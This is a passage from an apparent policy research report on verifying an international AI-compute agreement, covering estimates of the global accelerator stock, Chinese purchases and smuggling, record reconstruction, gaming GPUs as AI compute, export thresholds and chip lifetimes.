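Nvidia names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main locations, so an investigator would know where to begin. Tesla has disclosed another 120,000. That leaves about 1.9 million, and Epoch AI thinks that "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips, may own most of the Nvidia compute in this category. A fair guess, therefore, is that a diligent outsider couldn't name the owners of a million of those outside China's official holdings.

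Koopmanschap and Barten go further than the evidence allows when they treat the million as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Epoch AI assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group, so a verifier worried about China can't deduct China's 1.12 million as if those chips had been located. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't show that inspectors can see all of them. Epoch AI has identified the facilities for only 15 per cent of the stock, about 3 million H100-equivalents. A government that wanted to cheat could ask a well-known domestic company to leave some of its chips off the declaration, and those chips would come out of the 15.7 million.

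However, nobody is likely to have gathered all the untraced chips in one place, so many smaller holdings are the more realistic worry. Epoch AI gives a ratio of 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt for OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. At that ratio, a million H100-equivalents would need about 1.2 gigawatts, twice OpenAI's entire rented capacity at the end of 2024.

### Chinese purchases before each rule

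On three occasions when the United States tightened its chip controls on China, Chinese companies already had a legal supply of the affected chips.

| Rule | Chips bought beforehand | Evidence of the amount |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A100 | Probably 10 to 20 per cent of Nvidia's A100 sales |
| October 2023 | A800 and H800, versions made to comply with the 2022 rule | About 28,000 A800s in the last quarter of 2022 |
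| April 2025 | H20, made to comply with the 2023 rule | Almost $18 billion, or 220,000 H100-equivalents |

The A800 figure comes from Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, which put A100 sales at about 113,000 in the same quarter. Nvidia never published separate revenue for the A800 or H800, so Epoch AI infers how many of each were sold from total Chinese purchases.

Its median estimate for all official Nvidia sales to China since 2022 is 400,000 H100-equivalents, and the H20 makes up more than half. This unit understates the H20's value because it ignores memory. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed sharply but gave it more and faster memory than the H100 has. Chinese customers paid about $82,000 per H100-equivalent for the H20, presumably because of that memory. That is over three times the $25,000 that Epoch AI uses as the price of an H100.

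Sales figures don't distinguish stockpiling from ordinary growth, and company statements are suggestive but vague. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November 2023 that the company had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model for at least a couple more generations, but he gave no number. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* puts Chinese companies' total at about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 and 1.16 million at the end of 2025, so any reserves they held in 2023 are now a small part of what they own.

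The United States lifted its H20 restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip. The United States has since licensed exports of the stronger H200. Epoch AI notes that these exports must not reduce the capacity available to American customers. Nvidia had not begun shipping H200s by January 2026, and it is unclear how many have arrived since. If all 678,000 Nvidia accelerators in IDC's count for the first half of 2026 had been H200s, they would have raised China's end-2025 total by about 60 per cent, but the true contribution could be far smaller.

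Licensing chip exports gives verifiers one advantage over banning them. The seller has to tell a government who is buying, which creates a record that verifiers can later compare with a declaration.

### How many chips were smuggled

Holders of smuggled chips have the most reason to keep quiet about them. In *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, Gregory Allen of CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told him that it was under way by early 2024. Demand was strong, and CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports that only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China had been trained on Chinese chips.

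Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it counts about 282,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations. Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of these. In the first, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of it in China. The second is a gap in the holdings of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and nobody has shown publicly where the missing chips went.

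Epoch AI discounts these cases because some allegations may be false, then scales them up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of the trade, with a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent. Across that interval, this assumption alone can change the estimate eightfold. The export-side estimate has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

On the Chinese side it starts from dealers:

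smuggled chips = number of dealers × chips sold by each ÷ share of the trade that dealers handle

For 2024, the estimate assumes that 38 to 150 dealers each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips, and that dealers handled roughly 82 per cent of the trade. With 2025 included, the median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents.

The combined estimate is 660,000, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging the two simulations makes this interval narrower than the interval from either one alone, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. Both methods use some of the same cases, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

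Other estimates are similar. CNAS put the 2024 flow at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. These estimates are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. ChinaTalk's calculation starts from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's dealer model also borrows from CNAS. CNAS (2025) found more direct evidence by searching three Chinese online marketplaces, where it identified 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock that sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable.

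Epoch AI assumes that none of the smuggled chips came from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI. If so, its median estimate of smuggled chips is about a fifth of the 3.36 million with other owners, and its upper limit is almost half. Counting the median amount as Chinese would raise China's total from 1.12 to 1.78 million, or about 9 per cent of the world's stock. Epoch AI also uses customs data and domestic production to estimate shares of the compute delivered since 2022, and puts China's at about 10 per cent and the American share at 72 per cent. These shares are only loosely comparable with the ownership figures, because the customs data cover a later period and measure where chips went instead of who owns them.

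Chinese law does not prohibit selling these chips inside China, so a Chinese company could declare them to an international body without admitting an offence at home. The company would have less reason to omit them if the agreement promised not to use declarations against holders or their suppliers.

### Rebuilding the record

If states declare what they have on the first day, the verifier can compare their totals with past sales:

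unexplained chips = chips sold − chips declared − chips proven destroyed

Public estimates are too rough for this. A 5 per cent error in a total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about a million, as much as the whole amount Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for. The verifier would need the chipmakers' shipping records, preferably with serial numbers.

Even the chipmaker often knows only its direct buyer. Nvidia sells many chips to firms that build them into servers, and about a fifth of its revenue comes from customers with headquarters in Taiwan. Nvidia estimates that 76 per cent of the data-centre part of that revenue was for end customers in the United States and Europe, and its filings say it bases such estimates on purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. To find a chip's present owner, investigators would have to check the records of the server assembler,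 then the distributor, then anyone who resold the hardware. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for a "know your customer" scheme, under which sellers or cloud companies would have to identify who gets the computing power. This would improve records once the scheme began, but would do little to trace chips that had already changed hands.

Comparing import records with an inventory audit can reveal a possible shortage that neither import records nor a site visit would reveal alone. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. The comparison showed that about 50,000 chips might be missing, but not where they were.

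A single inspection also goes out of date. One broker's order of 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the installation, yet Epoch AI counts those chips as smuggled. Auditors would have to return, match serial numbers and account for any chips that had moved.

Electricity provides a rougher check on a declared site. CoreWeave had 850 megawatts in operation at the end of 2025, which would run 734,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene's ratio of chips to power. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave was running 781,000, about 6 per cent more. Both calculations rely on the company's reported power, so they aren't independent. Even so, a comparison of this kind should expose a declaration that is wrong by half, though not one that is wrong by a few per cent.

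### Initial declarations in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same task. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, under the non-proliferation treaties, states declare the amount and location of all nuclear material on their territory, and inspectors check those accounts by measurement and surveillance. To find undeclared facilities, inspectors depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies.

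The early system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, so governments greatly strengthened the rules. Baker finds no known major failure of the strongest version since then, though only a few states are known to have tested it.

North Korea is the clearest case in which inspectors had to reconstruct a state's past production. In 1992 it told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors' samples indicated several operations over a number of years. When the agency asked to examine two sites believed to hold the waste, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had good evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but they couldn't establish how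 much plutonium was missing from it.

Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in one respect, because they are separate, numbered objects. A plant that processes nuclear material always loses a little in pipes and waste, and every measurement has an error. But plutonium and the waste from making it carry physical traces of how and when it was made, while an accelerator leaves no such traces in a building after its owner moves it. Verifiers therefore have to rely on the maker's records instead of the chemical evidence used in North Korea. They can use those records only if the maker cooperates, which China's domestic chipmakers might not do.

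### Consolidation and location checks

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would go beyond declarations by requiring existing chips to be gathered in monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten find this measure in only one of the eight proposals they compare. It would make violations easier to prove, since any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents found elsewhere would be a violation whatever it was computing. The burden would fall mainly on small owners. The limit equals two ordinary eight-GPU servers, so the rule would cover university departments and small firms as well as cloud companies. It would also miss any chips that their holders conceal and nobody finds.

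Seven of the eight proposals include a register of chip locations. A register depends on honest entries unless the chip can help confirm where it is. In one design, trusted servers at known places send the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a signed answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

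A chip that answers a server after 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. This could confirm that the chip is in the right part of the world, but not in the right building. A chip that is switched off or disconnected gives no answer, so the verifier would know to ask its owner about it but not where to look.

Most of the baseline stock would fall outside such a scheme, since older chips lack the security features it needs. Starting early can reduce this problem. Baker recommends building an incomplete verification system before anyone needs a strong one, so that governments can close its gaps quickly when they find the political will. That is also a reason to put location checks into new chips before an agreement begins. At 2025's growth rate, one year's production with this feature would make up about two-thirds of the stock.

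## Gaming and consumer chips used for AI

Nvidia's top gaming card of 2022, the RTX 4090, and its successor, the RTX 5090, use chips made on the same family of TSMC processes as the H100. An inspector at TSMC would see the wafers but couldn't know whether a finished card went into a home computer or a warehouse with thousands of others. Unlike accelerators from a closed fab, gaming cards used for AI would be counted, but as the wrong kind of chip. The fifth premise, that the verifier can tell AI chips from other chips, can therefore fail even when the count is perfect.

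Inspecting a die doesn't show whether it will end up in a gaming card. According to Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*, Nvidia uses the same very large die, the GB202, in the RTX 5090 gaming card and in the RTX PRO 6000, which has 96 GB of memory, three times as much. In a conference presentation, NVIDIA (2025) described its gaming and data-centre chips as versions of one architecture, with HBM and fast links added to the data-centre versions.

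Scher and colleagues proposed identifying AI chips by their large HBM capacity and matrix-multiplication units. Gaming cards have the matrix units because games now use small AI models to sharpen images and generate extra frames. The RTX 5090 has 680 matrix units, and NVIDIA expects all games to use AI for rendering eventually. But the cards use GDDR, the usual memory for graphics cards, instead of HBM, so a count at HBM plants misses them.

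### Six cards for one H100

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic | 165 TFLOPS | 210 TFLOPS | 989 TFLOPS |
| Memory | 24 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.0 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Link to other chips, both directions | about 64 GB/s | about 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Power limit | 450 W | 575 W | 700 W |
| Chips needed to match one H100 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 1 |
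| Power of those chips | 2,690 W | 2,710 W | 700 W |

The arithmetic figures are for dense calculation. Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high, which apply only if half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a fixed pattern. On the dense figures, six RTX 4090s match one H100 but draw almost four times the power. The RTX 5090 is faster but no more efficient, so a fleet built to match the same H100s would need fewer cards but the same electricity.

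The sixfold gap between the RTX 4090 and the H100 is partly Nvidia's choice. When a chip multiplies 16-bit numbers, it adds up the products, and training normally keeps the running total in 32 bits to limit rounding errors. The RTX 4090 reaches 330 TFLOPS with a 16-bit total but exactly half that with a 32-bit total, while the H100 is equally fast with either. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says Nvidia has artificially limited the AI performance of some consumer cards. At the higher speed, three RTX 4090s would match an H100, so a verifier who relies on the factor of six may be counting only half the cards' capacity for work that tolerates the rounding.

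Price is not a barrier to using gaming cards for AI. Six RTX 4090s cost about $9,600 at the original list price of $1,599 each, compared with $25,000 to $30,000 for an H100. The extra two kilowatts they draw would add about $1,400 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. IAPS also finds that high-end consumer cards offer three to six times more theoretical performance per dollar.

RTX 4090 cards use a lot of silicon for the AI compute they provide. By the formula used earlier for the V100, a wafer has room for about 89 RTX 4090 dies, which equal 15 H100s in compute, or for about 63 H100 dies. A chipmaker that wanted to add AI compute in secret would therefore gain little by labelling its wafers as gaming products. The cards that people have already bought for other reasons are a more realistic concern.

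### What the cards can and can't do

Six RTX 4090s together have 144 GB of memory and 6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, both well above an H100's. But the memory is split across six cards with slow connections between them, which matters more for some jobs than others.

Consumer chips are least suited to training large models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the software stores the parameter itself, the correction it is about to apply, and several running averages. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1,120 GB. Holding that much takes 14 H100s or 47 RTX 4090s, and the cards have to exchange intermediate results many times in every training step.

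Even a model that fits on one card runs into the slow links when many cards train it together. Each card works on different data, and then all of them have to agree on one set of corrections. For a model with a billion parameters, the corrections take up 2 GB, and with the usual method each card sends about twice that amount:

time to exchange corrections ≈ 4 GB ÷ speed of the link in one direction

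The exchange takes about 0.13 seconds at the RTX 4090's 32 GB/s and 0.009 seconds at the H100's 450 GB/s. A gaming fleet with the same total arithmetic would finish its calculations just as quickly but take 14 times as long to complete the exchange. Software can hide some of the delay by starting the next calculation early. In fleets of thousands, both kinds of chip also depend on slower networks between servers, which narrows the gap somewhat.

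IAPS estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer cards in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035. The threefold gap is smaller than the rated speeds in the table suggest, which could be because IAPS used the RTX 4090's faster mode. Either way, the estimate implies that experts didn't expect the slow links to be a severe handicap. IAPS also lists unsuitable drivers, bulky cards and a lack of technical support among the obstacles, but thinks a substantial engineering effort could overcome them.

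Running a trained model on gaming cards is much easier than training one. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fits on one H100 or on three or four RTX 4090s. A smaller model fits on one card, so six cards can serve six users without exchanging data. To produce each piece of text for a single user, a chip must read the whole model from memory, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. With each chip serving one user at a time, six RTX 4090s could produce 1.8 times as much text as one H100. The H100 produces more than the six cards when it serves many users at once, because each read of the model then serves all of them.

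Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a new task, can also work well on gaming cards. Popular methods keep the original parameters fixed and train a small set of additional ones, so they need only slightly more memory than running the model.

### How large is the pool?

Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 excludes gaming GPUs. The best public evidence on their number comes from Jon Peddie, a market analyst who tracks graphics boards, the add-in cards for desktop computers. Peddie (2026), in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, put shipments at 12.5 million boards for the second quarter of 2026 and forecast an installed base of 193 million by 2030. Nvidia had 94 per cent of the market at the end of 2025, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA and GeForce RTX has 94% of the discrete GPU market*.

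These figures are approximate. Peddie's *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter* (2026) gave 11.8 million for the previous quarter, which makes the increase 6 per cent instead of the 10 per cent in the later headline. I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-In Board Shipments Drop to 11M in Q4 2025* (2026) gives 11.5 million for the last quarter of 2025, while PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) gives 11.9 million. PC Gamer also notes that shipped cards may not have been sold yet. About 48 million boards a year is a reasonable round number.

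Most of these boards are much weaker than an RTX 4090, and Nvidia doesn't publish sales by model. A survey of users of Steam, the largest store for PC games, gives a rough idea. 3DTested's *Nvidia RTX 4090 cards reportedly hoarded for sale to China* reports that 0.62 per cent of them had an RTX 4090 about a year after its launch. If the same share applied to an installed base of about 190 million boards, then:

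RTX 4090s in use, late 2023 ≈ 0.62% × 190 million ≈ 1.2 million

A leak reported in TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 sales hit 130,000* supports a similar estimate. According to the leak, Nvidia shipped 130,000 of the cards in their first weeks on sale. If that took six weeks and the pace continued, Nvidia would have shipped about 1.1 million in the first year. Neither source is strong, because Steam users aren't typical computer owners and sales are usually fastest at launch. At 1.2 million top cards a year, people would have bought about 5 million RTX 4090s and 5090s by late 2026, though the true number could easily be half or double that.

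| Group of cards | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| All boards in use, at an assumed average of 30 TFLOPS | 190 million | 5.8 million |
| One year's shipments, at an assumed average of 50 TFLOPS | 48 million | 2.4 million |
| RTX 4090s and 5090s sold since late 2022 | 5 million | 900,000 |
| A tenth of those | 500,000 | 90,000 |

On paper, the world's graphics boards amount to more than a quarter of the accelerators sold by the end of 2025. Almost none of that is available to a single actor, because it is spread across tens of millions of homes. One year's boards equal about a tenth of the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026, so leaving them out understates the world total only modestly.

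The amount that one buyer could collect matters more. Matching 100,000 H100s would take about 600,000 RTX 4090s, which would cost $960 million at list price and draw 270 megawatts, slightly more than the V100 fleet described earlier. That is only 1 per cent of a year's graphics boards, too few to stand out in Peddie's totals. But it is about half of a year's top cards, so Nvidia and its distributors would almost certainly notice. A verifier would therefore need the companies' sales figures by model, which aren't public.

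Before GPT-5 existed, IAPS simulated a determined ten-year Chinese effort to stockpile consumer GPUs. It found that a well-resourced buyer could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of them, and that better policy and enforcement could cut the number to about a third. IAPS considers its largest scenario implausible because buying that many would provoke new American restrictions. The stockpile would have at most about a fifth of the computing power of China's own AI chips. A million RTX 4090s would be about 170,000 H100-equivalents, or 19 per cent of Huawei's expected output for 2026 alone.

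### Earlier bulk purchases

In 2010 the US Air Force Research Laboratory built a supercomputer from about 1,700 PlayStation 3 consoles for roughly $2 million. The consoles were cheap because Sony priced them for families and expected to profit from games. The Air Force bought them openly, and they made up a tiny share of Sony's sales. That year, Sony also issued a software update that stopped owners from installing another operating system. A manufacturer can make new consumer devices less useful for computing, but devices people already own are much harder to change, especially if their owners decline the update.

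Cryptocurrency mining used gaming cards on a far larger scale. Until September 2022, people mined Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, mostly with graphics cards. At its peak that year, the network performed roughly 1,000 trillion of its standard calculations per second. An RTX 3080, a popular card of the time, performed about 100 million, so the network was equivalent to about 10 million of them. Buyers can evidently take millions of gaming cards out of the gaming market within a few years. But these cards had thousands of owners, and mining requires almost no communication between cards, so it doesn't show that anyone could train a large model on such a fleet.

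Mining also shows that owners can repurpose hardware without new production. CoreWeave began as an Ethereum miner. When Ethereum mining ended, miners had to sell their cards or find other work for them, and fab records would not show which they chose.

A verifier who finds a site with a large, steady electricity load has to look inside to learn whether it holds gaming cards, because cryptocurrency mines can draw as much power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. That is an average of about 75 megawatts each, enough to run 167,000 RTX 4090s, not counting power for cooling. Most large mining sites today use chips that can only mine Bitcoin, so the count doesn't measure hidden AI compute.

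The cards' inefficiency helps the verifier, because a gaming fleet becomes visible to satellites at little more than a third of the computing power of an H100 fleet. Satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts. That much power would run about 10,000 H100s with their servers, by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. It would run 22,000 RTX 4090s, which are equivalent to only 3,700 H100s, and fewer still once the computers that house the cards are counted.

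China has the best-documented trade in gaming cards for AI. IAPS cites news reports that Chinese workshops refit the cards for servers, adding memory or changing their shape, and that resellers stockpile them. The number of converted cards is uncertain. Prices of unconverted cards show strong demand, though some of it came from gamers. The Star's *Nvidia's top gamer graphics card caught up in US-China trade war* (2023) reported RTX 4090s on the Chinese marketplace Taobao for up to 29,000 yuan, or $3,970. At that price, six cards cost almost as much as an H100, so most of the savings disappear.

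Buyers' interest in gaming cards depends on what else they can get. If China makes enough AI chips of its own and develops good software for them, IAPS expects little incentive to use gaming cards except in the short term. The United States eased licensing of H200 exports in January 2026 (Mayer Brown, *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem*, 2026), which weakens the incentive further. An agreement that cut off the supply of accelerators would make gaming cards more attractive.

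### Where export rules draw the line

American export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance:

total processing performance = peak trillions of operations per second × bits per number

In October 2023 the United States set the main threshold for its chip export controls at a score of 4,800. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. The H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The RTX 4090 scores 330 × 16, or about 5,300, because the rule counts its faster mode. This exceeded the threshold by about 10 per cent, so Nvidia needed a licence to sell the RTX 4090 in China.

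The effects also reached gamers outside China. PC Gamer's *RTX 4090s reportedly being stockpiled as China ban looms* reported that the cheapest RTX 4090 at the American retailer Newegg was selling for $1,999, a quarter above list price. It also repeated an unverified claim that traders in Vietnam were hoarding cards for China.

Nvidia soon designed a card that complied, the RTX 4090 D, and launched it in China at the end of 2023. It has 11 per cent fewer processing units than the RTX 4090 and scores about 4,700. The RTX 5090 D of 2025 keeps all the graphics units of the ordinary RTX 5090 but has 29 per cent less AI performance, which brings its score to about 4,750. Both scores are just below the threshold. For a verifier, these cards are almost the same as the originals, since a buyer could make up for the reduction by buying 12 to 40 per cent more of them.

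The rules also depend on a chip's intended use. IAPS explains that high-end consumer cards can qualify for an exception from the licence requirement, at the government's discretion, because their makers don't design or market them for data centres. It recommends keeping this distinction for now, because nobody has proposed a technical definition that chip designers couldn't get around. But a verifier needs to know how buyers actually use the chips, and marketing shows only what the seller intends. Nvidia's driver licence already forbids using its gaming cards in data centres, though this deters large Western companies more than it would a government that had decided to cheat.

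### Where draft agreements draw the line

Scher and colleagues write that there is no "bright line" between AI chips and other chips, so their limit of 16 H100-equivalents, measured in total processing performance, applies to any cluster of chips that could train or run AI. A second limit of 1,280 GB applies to the cluster's accelerator memory.

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Cards that exceed the performance limit | 48 | 38 |
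| Cards that exceed the memory limit | 54 | 41 |

The drafters chose a limit that ordinary people would not cross by accident, noting that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. But 48 RTX 4090s cost about $77,000 at list price. Read literally, the draft also covers chips that are merely in the same place, so a large internet café or e-sports arena could need monitoring. Negotiators could exempt such places in the annex that defines AI chips, but an exemption for cafés would need its own checks.

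A group of 47 RTX 4090s would stay just under both limits. The draft forbids retraining an existing model with more than 10²³ operations. Under the draft's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, the 47 cards would reach that amount in about five months. Training a new model up to the prohibited level of 10²⁴ operations would take about four years. Gaming cards would probably achieve less than 50 per cent utilisation, so both would take longer. The hardware limits still leave more room for altering existing models than for training new ones, and retraining suits gaming cards better.

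Inspectors could also try to distinguish AI from other uses of the same chips. The draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, would let them do this by restricting the numerical precision of chips in declared clusters. This could help at a site that claims to do scientific simulation, which often needs high-precision arithmetic. It would help little at a site that claims to run games for remote players, because games increasingly use the same low-precision arithmetic as AI. It also wouldn't cover undeclared sites.

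### Phones, laptops and Apple's chips

Phones and laptops outnumber graphics boards but offer even less computing power per device. Peddie's *PC GPU shipments increased 10.4% Q-Q, up 1.1% Y-Y* (2026) counts 75.5 million graphics processors for personal computers in the second quarter of 2026. That is six times the number of boards, and most of the processors not on boards are small units built into the main processor. Matching an H100's 8-bit speed would take 28 phones using the AI block in Huawei's newest phone chip, but each phone has its own battery, little memory and a slow connection. Apple's desktop chips are a harder case, because the processor and graphics unit share one large memory. Apple has sold its M3 Ultra with up to 512 GB, so three of these computers would exceed the draft's memory limit if shared memory counts, although they would be far below its limit on arithmetic. CSET's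 *A Growing Yard* describes how designers are adding matrix units to ordinary processors, and how American export controls have begun to cover some of these processors. A definition based on memory or matrix units will therefore cover more and more ordinary computers.

### Exempting consumers or covering bulk holdings

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose security hardware in AI chips that could prove or restrict how owners use them. They think an agreement could probably exempt consumer cards, though they accept that the best ones are not dramatically weaker than data-centre chips. They expect inspections and intelligence services to quickly detect a state or large company using gaming cards on a large scale, and they think there are too few cards for a stockpile to go unnoticed. They also doubt that anyone will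 ever train a very powerful model across large numbers of home computers. Whether that is possible depends on how well training can be spread over many sites.

Cost and privacy are both reasons not to register every consumer graphics card. A verifier would have to record about 190 million devices, mostly in private homes, to cover roughly 6 million H100-equivalents of computing power. Five American companies hold more than twice that much in their data centres. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try. Aarne and Petrie add that recalling cards already in use would be impractical, so restricting new cards would do little to stop anyone who could buy old ones.

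Their argument about small users is weaker. They expect malicious groups to use gaming cards mainly for running and fine-tuning models, and think these groups would pose little threat because developers would keep the parameters of powerful models secure. But developers have already published the parameters of many capable models, as Scher and colleagues point out, and can't undo their release. For these models, access to the cards is one of the few remaining limits on what a small group can do.

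Governments could exempt individual buyers and still restrict bulk stockpiles. Aarne and Petrie themselves want governments to stop any one actor from stockpiling consumer cards, and suggest asking distributors to document that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers. They also suggest a small tax on fast networking or general programmability, which would encourage companies to sell devices more like game consoles. Scher and colleagues want governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, which is three RTX 4090s by total processing performance. A single gamer would stay below that threshold, but many small studios and laboratories wouldn't, so a verifier might prefer a higher threshold for sales and rely on the cluster limit for purchases below it.

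Checks on bulk purchases work best for new cards sold by a few large distributors. They miss second-hand cards, which may have had several private owners, and purchases split among many buyers. Buying 600,000 cards in these ways without raising prices would be difficult, but buying a few hundred would not.

The exemption may also be temporary. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given AI capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued and the verifier lowered the cluster limit at the same rate, the limit would fall from 16 H100-equivalents to a single RTX 4090 in about three and a half years. The drafters want to restrict AI research partly to prevent this, because an agreement that required monitoring individual gaming cards would probably be unworkable.

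## How long deployed chips keep working

The sixth premise is that old chips soon stop mattering, so a verifier who counts only new production will have counted nearly everything within a few years. Whether this is true depends on what ends a chip's life. A chip's physical lifetime ends when it fails beyond repair. Its economic lifetime ends when the owner would gain more by using its electricity and space for a newer chip. Its accounting lifetime is the period over which the owner spreads its purchase price in the books.

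A company that can buy better chips usually replaces old ones while they still work, but a government or company that can't get more chips has a strong incentive to run its old ones until they break. Physical lifetime therefore matters most to a verifier.

### Interruptions and dead chips

Reports from large training runs can make accelerators look very fragile. Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on about 16,000 GPUs, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours. GPU problems caused 58.7 per cent of them, about 246. All the GPUs in such a run work in step, so a fault in one can stop the whole job. As a worst case, suppose that each of these problems destroyed a chip:

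yearly loss = (246 ÷ 16,000) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 10%

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and 32 per cent of them came from the GPUs' memory, computing circuits or cooling. If each server held eight GPUs, the same worst-case assumption gives a yearly loss of about 3 per cent. For 100,000 GPUs, however, the paper gives one failure every 18 minutes, which is nearly three times as high a rate per GPU and would mean a yearly loss of 9 per cent.

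The true losses must be well below these figures, because most faults leave the chip usable. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 Nvidia GPUs at the University of Illinois over 855 days. Many errors needed only a reset of the GPU or a restart of its server, though one recovery took 23 hours. Recent Nvidia chips also have spare rows of memory and switch to one when a row goes bad. The operators replaced GPUs that repeatedly failed to make this switch. On average, GPU servers were available 99.5 per cent of the time.

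Frequent faults still reduce a fleet's output. Cui and colleagues estimate that large jobs need 5 to 20 per cent more GPUs than they use at any moment. IBM lost less than 10 per cent of its training time to failures, according to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024). A verifier can treat both as modest deductions from output, separate from the number of chips that fail permanently each year.

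### Fleets that ran for years

The best long-term data come from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analyses the 19,319 GPUs that the laboratory installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220 had one of two serious errors that often led to replacement. The other 15,099 had no recorded failure, but the operators removed some of them before they had run for seven years.

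The laboratory's study, *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, covers more than 100,000 GPU-years of combined running time. Failures were rare among the GPUs installed later, so Titan lost a little over 4 per cent of its GPUs a year to recorded failures. But the operators installed more than 30,000 GPUs in a machine that held 18,688 at a time, so they must have removed over 11,000, many of them before any recorded failure. Counting every removed GPU as a failure would raise the loss to about 11 per cent a year.

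Titan's failures had causes besides age. The two errors often came from faulty resistors on the circuit boards, and the laboratory had to repair the GPUs in three rounds. Heat also had a large effect. Goedecke, a software engineer, found that over 95 per cent of GPUs in the best-cooled part of the machine survived for three years. After six years, survival there ranged from just over 60 to over 90 per cent, depending on the GPU's position.

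*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, infers a much higher failure rate from Titan. It takes 2.8 years as the average time to failure and assumes that 30 per cent of computing hardware is lost each year. At that rate, 100,000 GPU-years would have produced about 30,000 failures, seven times the number that Min and colleagues report for the older GPUs. The 2.8 years is probably the average age at failure of the GPUs that failed, which leaves out the many that didn't.

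Newer chips seem to have lasted at least as well. Oak Ridge's next supercomputer, Summit, used more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that the laboratory had to replace them in bulk. He also mentions an anonymous claim that an academic cluster lost under 20 per cent of its GPUs in six years, which would be less than 4 per cent a year.

For *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100 GPUs that data centres had discarded, and ran it for a year. It had 58 incidents, of which 50 needed only a reset. The other eight required new parts: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. Cao and colleagues report a yearly device failure rate of 6.25 per cent, but this counts all eight parts against the number of GPUs. The failure rate for GPUs alone was 0.8 per cent. That rate excludes weak GPUs, which they had rejected in testing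 beforehand. Because it is based on a single failure, the true rate could be as high as 4 per cent.

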